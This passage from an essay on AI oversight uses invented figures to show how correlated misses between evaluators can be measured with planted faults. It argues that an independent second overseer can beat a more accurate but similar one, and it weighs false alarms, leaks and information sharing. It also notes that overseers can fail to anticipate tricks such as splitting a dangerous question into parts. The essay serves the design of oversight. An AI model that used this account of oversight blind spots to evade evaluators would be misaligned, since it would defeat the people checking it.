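The first overseer misses 20 faults and the second misses 25. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 5 (0.20 × 0.25 × 100), but they both miss 15. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates, the correlation between their misses is

ρ = (P(both miss) − *m*₁*m*₂) / √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

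which here is about 0.58. The more useful figure for someone choosing a second overseer is that it catches only 5 of the 20 faults that the first one missed.

That figure is uncertain because it depends on only 20 faults. The second overseer missed 75% of them, but the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Good overseers make the estimate even less certain because they leave fewer missed faults to study. Researchers could save time by showing all the faults to the first overseer and giving the others mainly the ones it missed, along with enough ordinary models to hide the selection.

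Secrecy would be difficult, as the leaked guards' test at Y-12 showed, and overseers that expected planted faults might work harder than usual.

Planters can also only plant faults that somebody has already thought of. If neither they nor the overseers had imagined splitting a question into parts, the overseers could catch every planted fault and still miss the forty-question trick. Ghanem's proposal to compare planted flaws with a system's own flaws partly deals with this, as would a record of real dangers discovered after release. Planters from outside the field could also help.

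### Accuracy or independence?

A planted-fault test could change which overseer a government hires. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first overseer misses 10% of dangers and there are two candidates for the second overseer. One is accurate but works much like the first overseer. The other is less accurate, but its misses are independent of the first overseer's.

| Candidate | Dangers it misses overall | Share it misses of those the first missed | Dangers that both overseers miss |
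|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but similar | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Weaker but independent | 30% | 30% | 3% |

The first overseer misses 100 of 1,000 dangers. The more accurate candidate for second overseer would also miss 60 of those 100, while the weaker candidate would miss only 30. The weaker candidate is therefore the better choice, even though it misses three times as many dangers overall. A government that ranked the candidates by general test scores would choose the wrong one.

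To detect this difference reliably, researchers would need about 45 faults that the first overseer had missed, and so about 450 planted faults in all. (That gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.)

The answer can change if the first overseer is sometimes absent, as AISI was when the White House asked developers to delay its access. The second overseer then works alone, and the accurate candidate misses 10% of dangers while the independent one misses 30%. The accurate candidate becomes the better choice if the first overseer is absent for more than about 13% of models.

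Independence also adds false alarms. Suppose each of the three overseers raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models, and the accurate candidate repeats 60% of the first overseer's false alarms. If either overseer in a pair can block a release, the similar pair blocks 7% of safe models and the independent pair blocks 9.75%. In a group of 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, the independent pair stops on average 0.3 more dangerous models and blocks 27 more safe ones, or about 90 extra safe models blocked for each extra dangerous model stopped. That could be worthwhile for a danger like a pandemic, especially if a false alarm leads only to another week of tests.

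### Leaks, scarce experts and lost learning

Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each evaluator had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year (an invented figure), ten evaluators would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive work on the developer's premises, vetting evaluators and limiting what they can take away. Separate question banks also limit the damage, because a developer or attacker who obtains one overseer's questions can't use them to prepare for the others.

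Finding enough experts is harder. Six people who understand both biology and AI models might do better as one team than as three teams of two, if each pair would lack a skill the work requires. An overseer with too few specialists could be independent of the others and still add almost nothing. Until there are more experts, overseers may do better to share routine testing and reserve separate teams for the few dangers that could cause a catastrophe.

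Overseers that never talk would also stop learning from each other. If the outside evaluator found the forty-question trick and kept it secret, AISI might miss the same trick in the next model. Some details need protection, and UK AISI reports that Canada's AI institute recommends explaining a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous material.

Timing can resolve much of this conflict. Overseers lose little by telling each other about dangers they have already found, since nobody benefits when the others miss them, but they lose more by agreeing in advance how to search. An evaluator could therefore plan and run its tests alone, seal its verdict and then tell the others what it found. The next round of tests would start from a longer list of known dangers, but each evaluator would still have to reserve some time for questions that aren't on the list.
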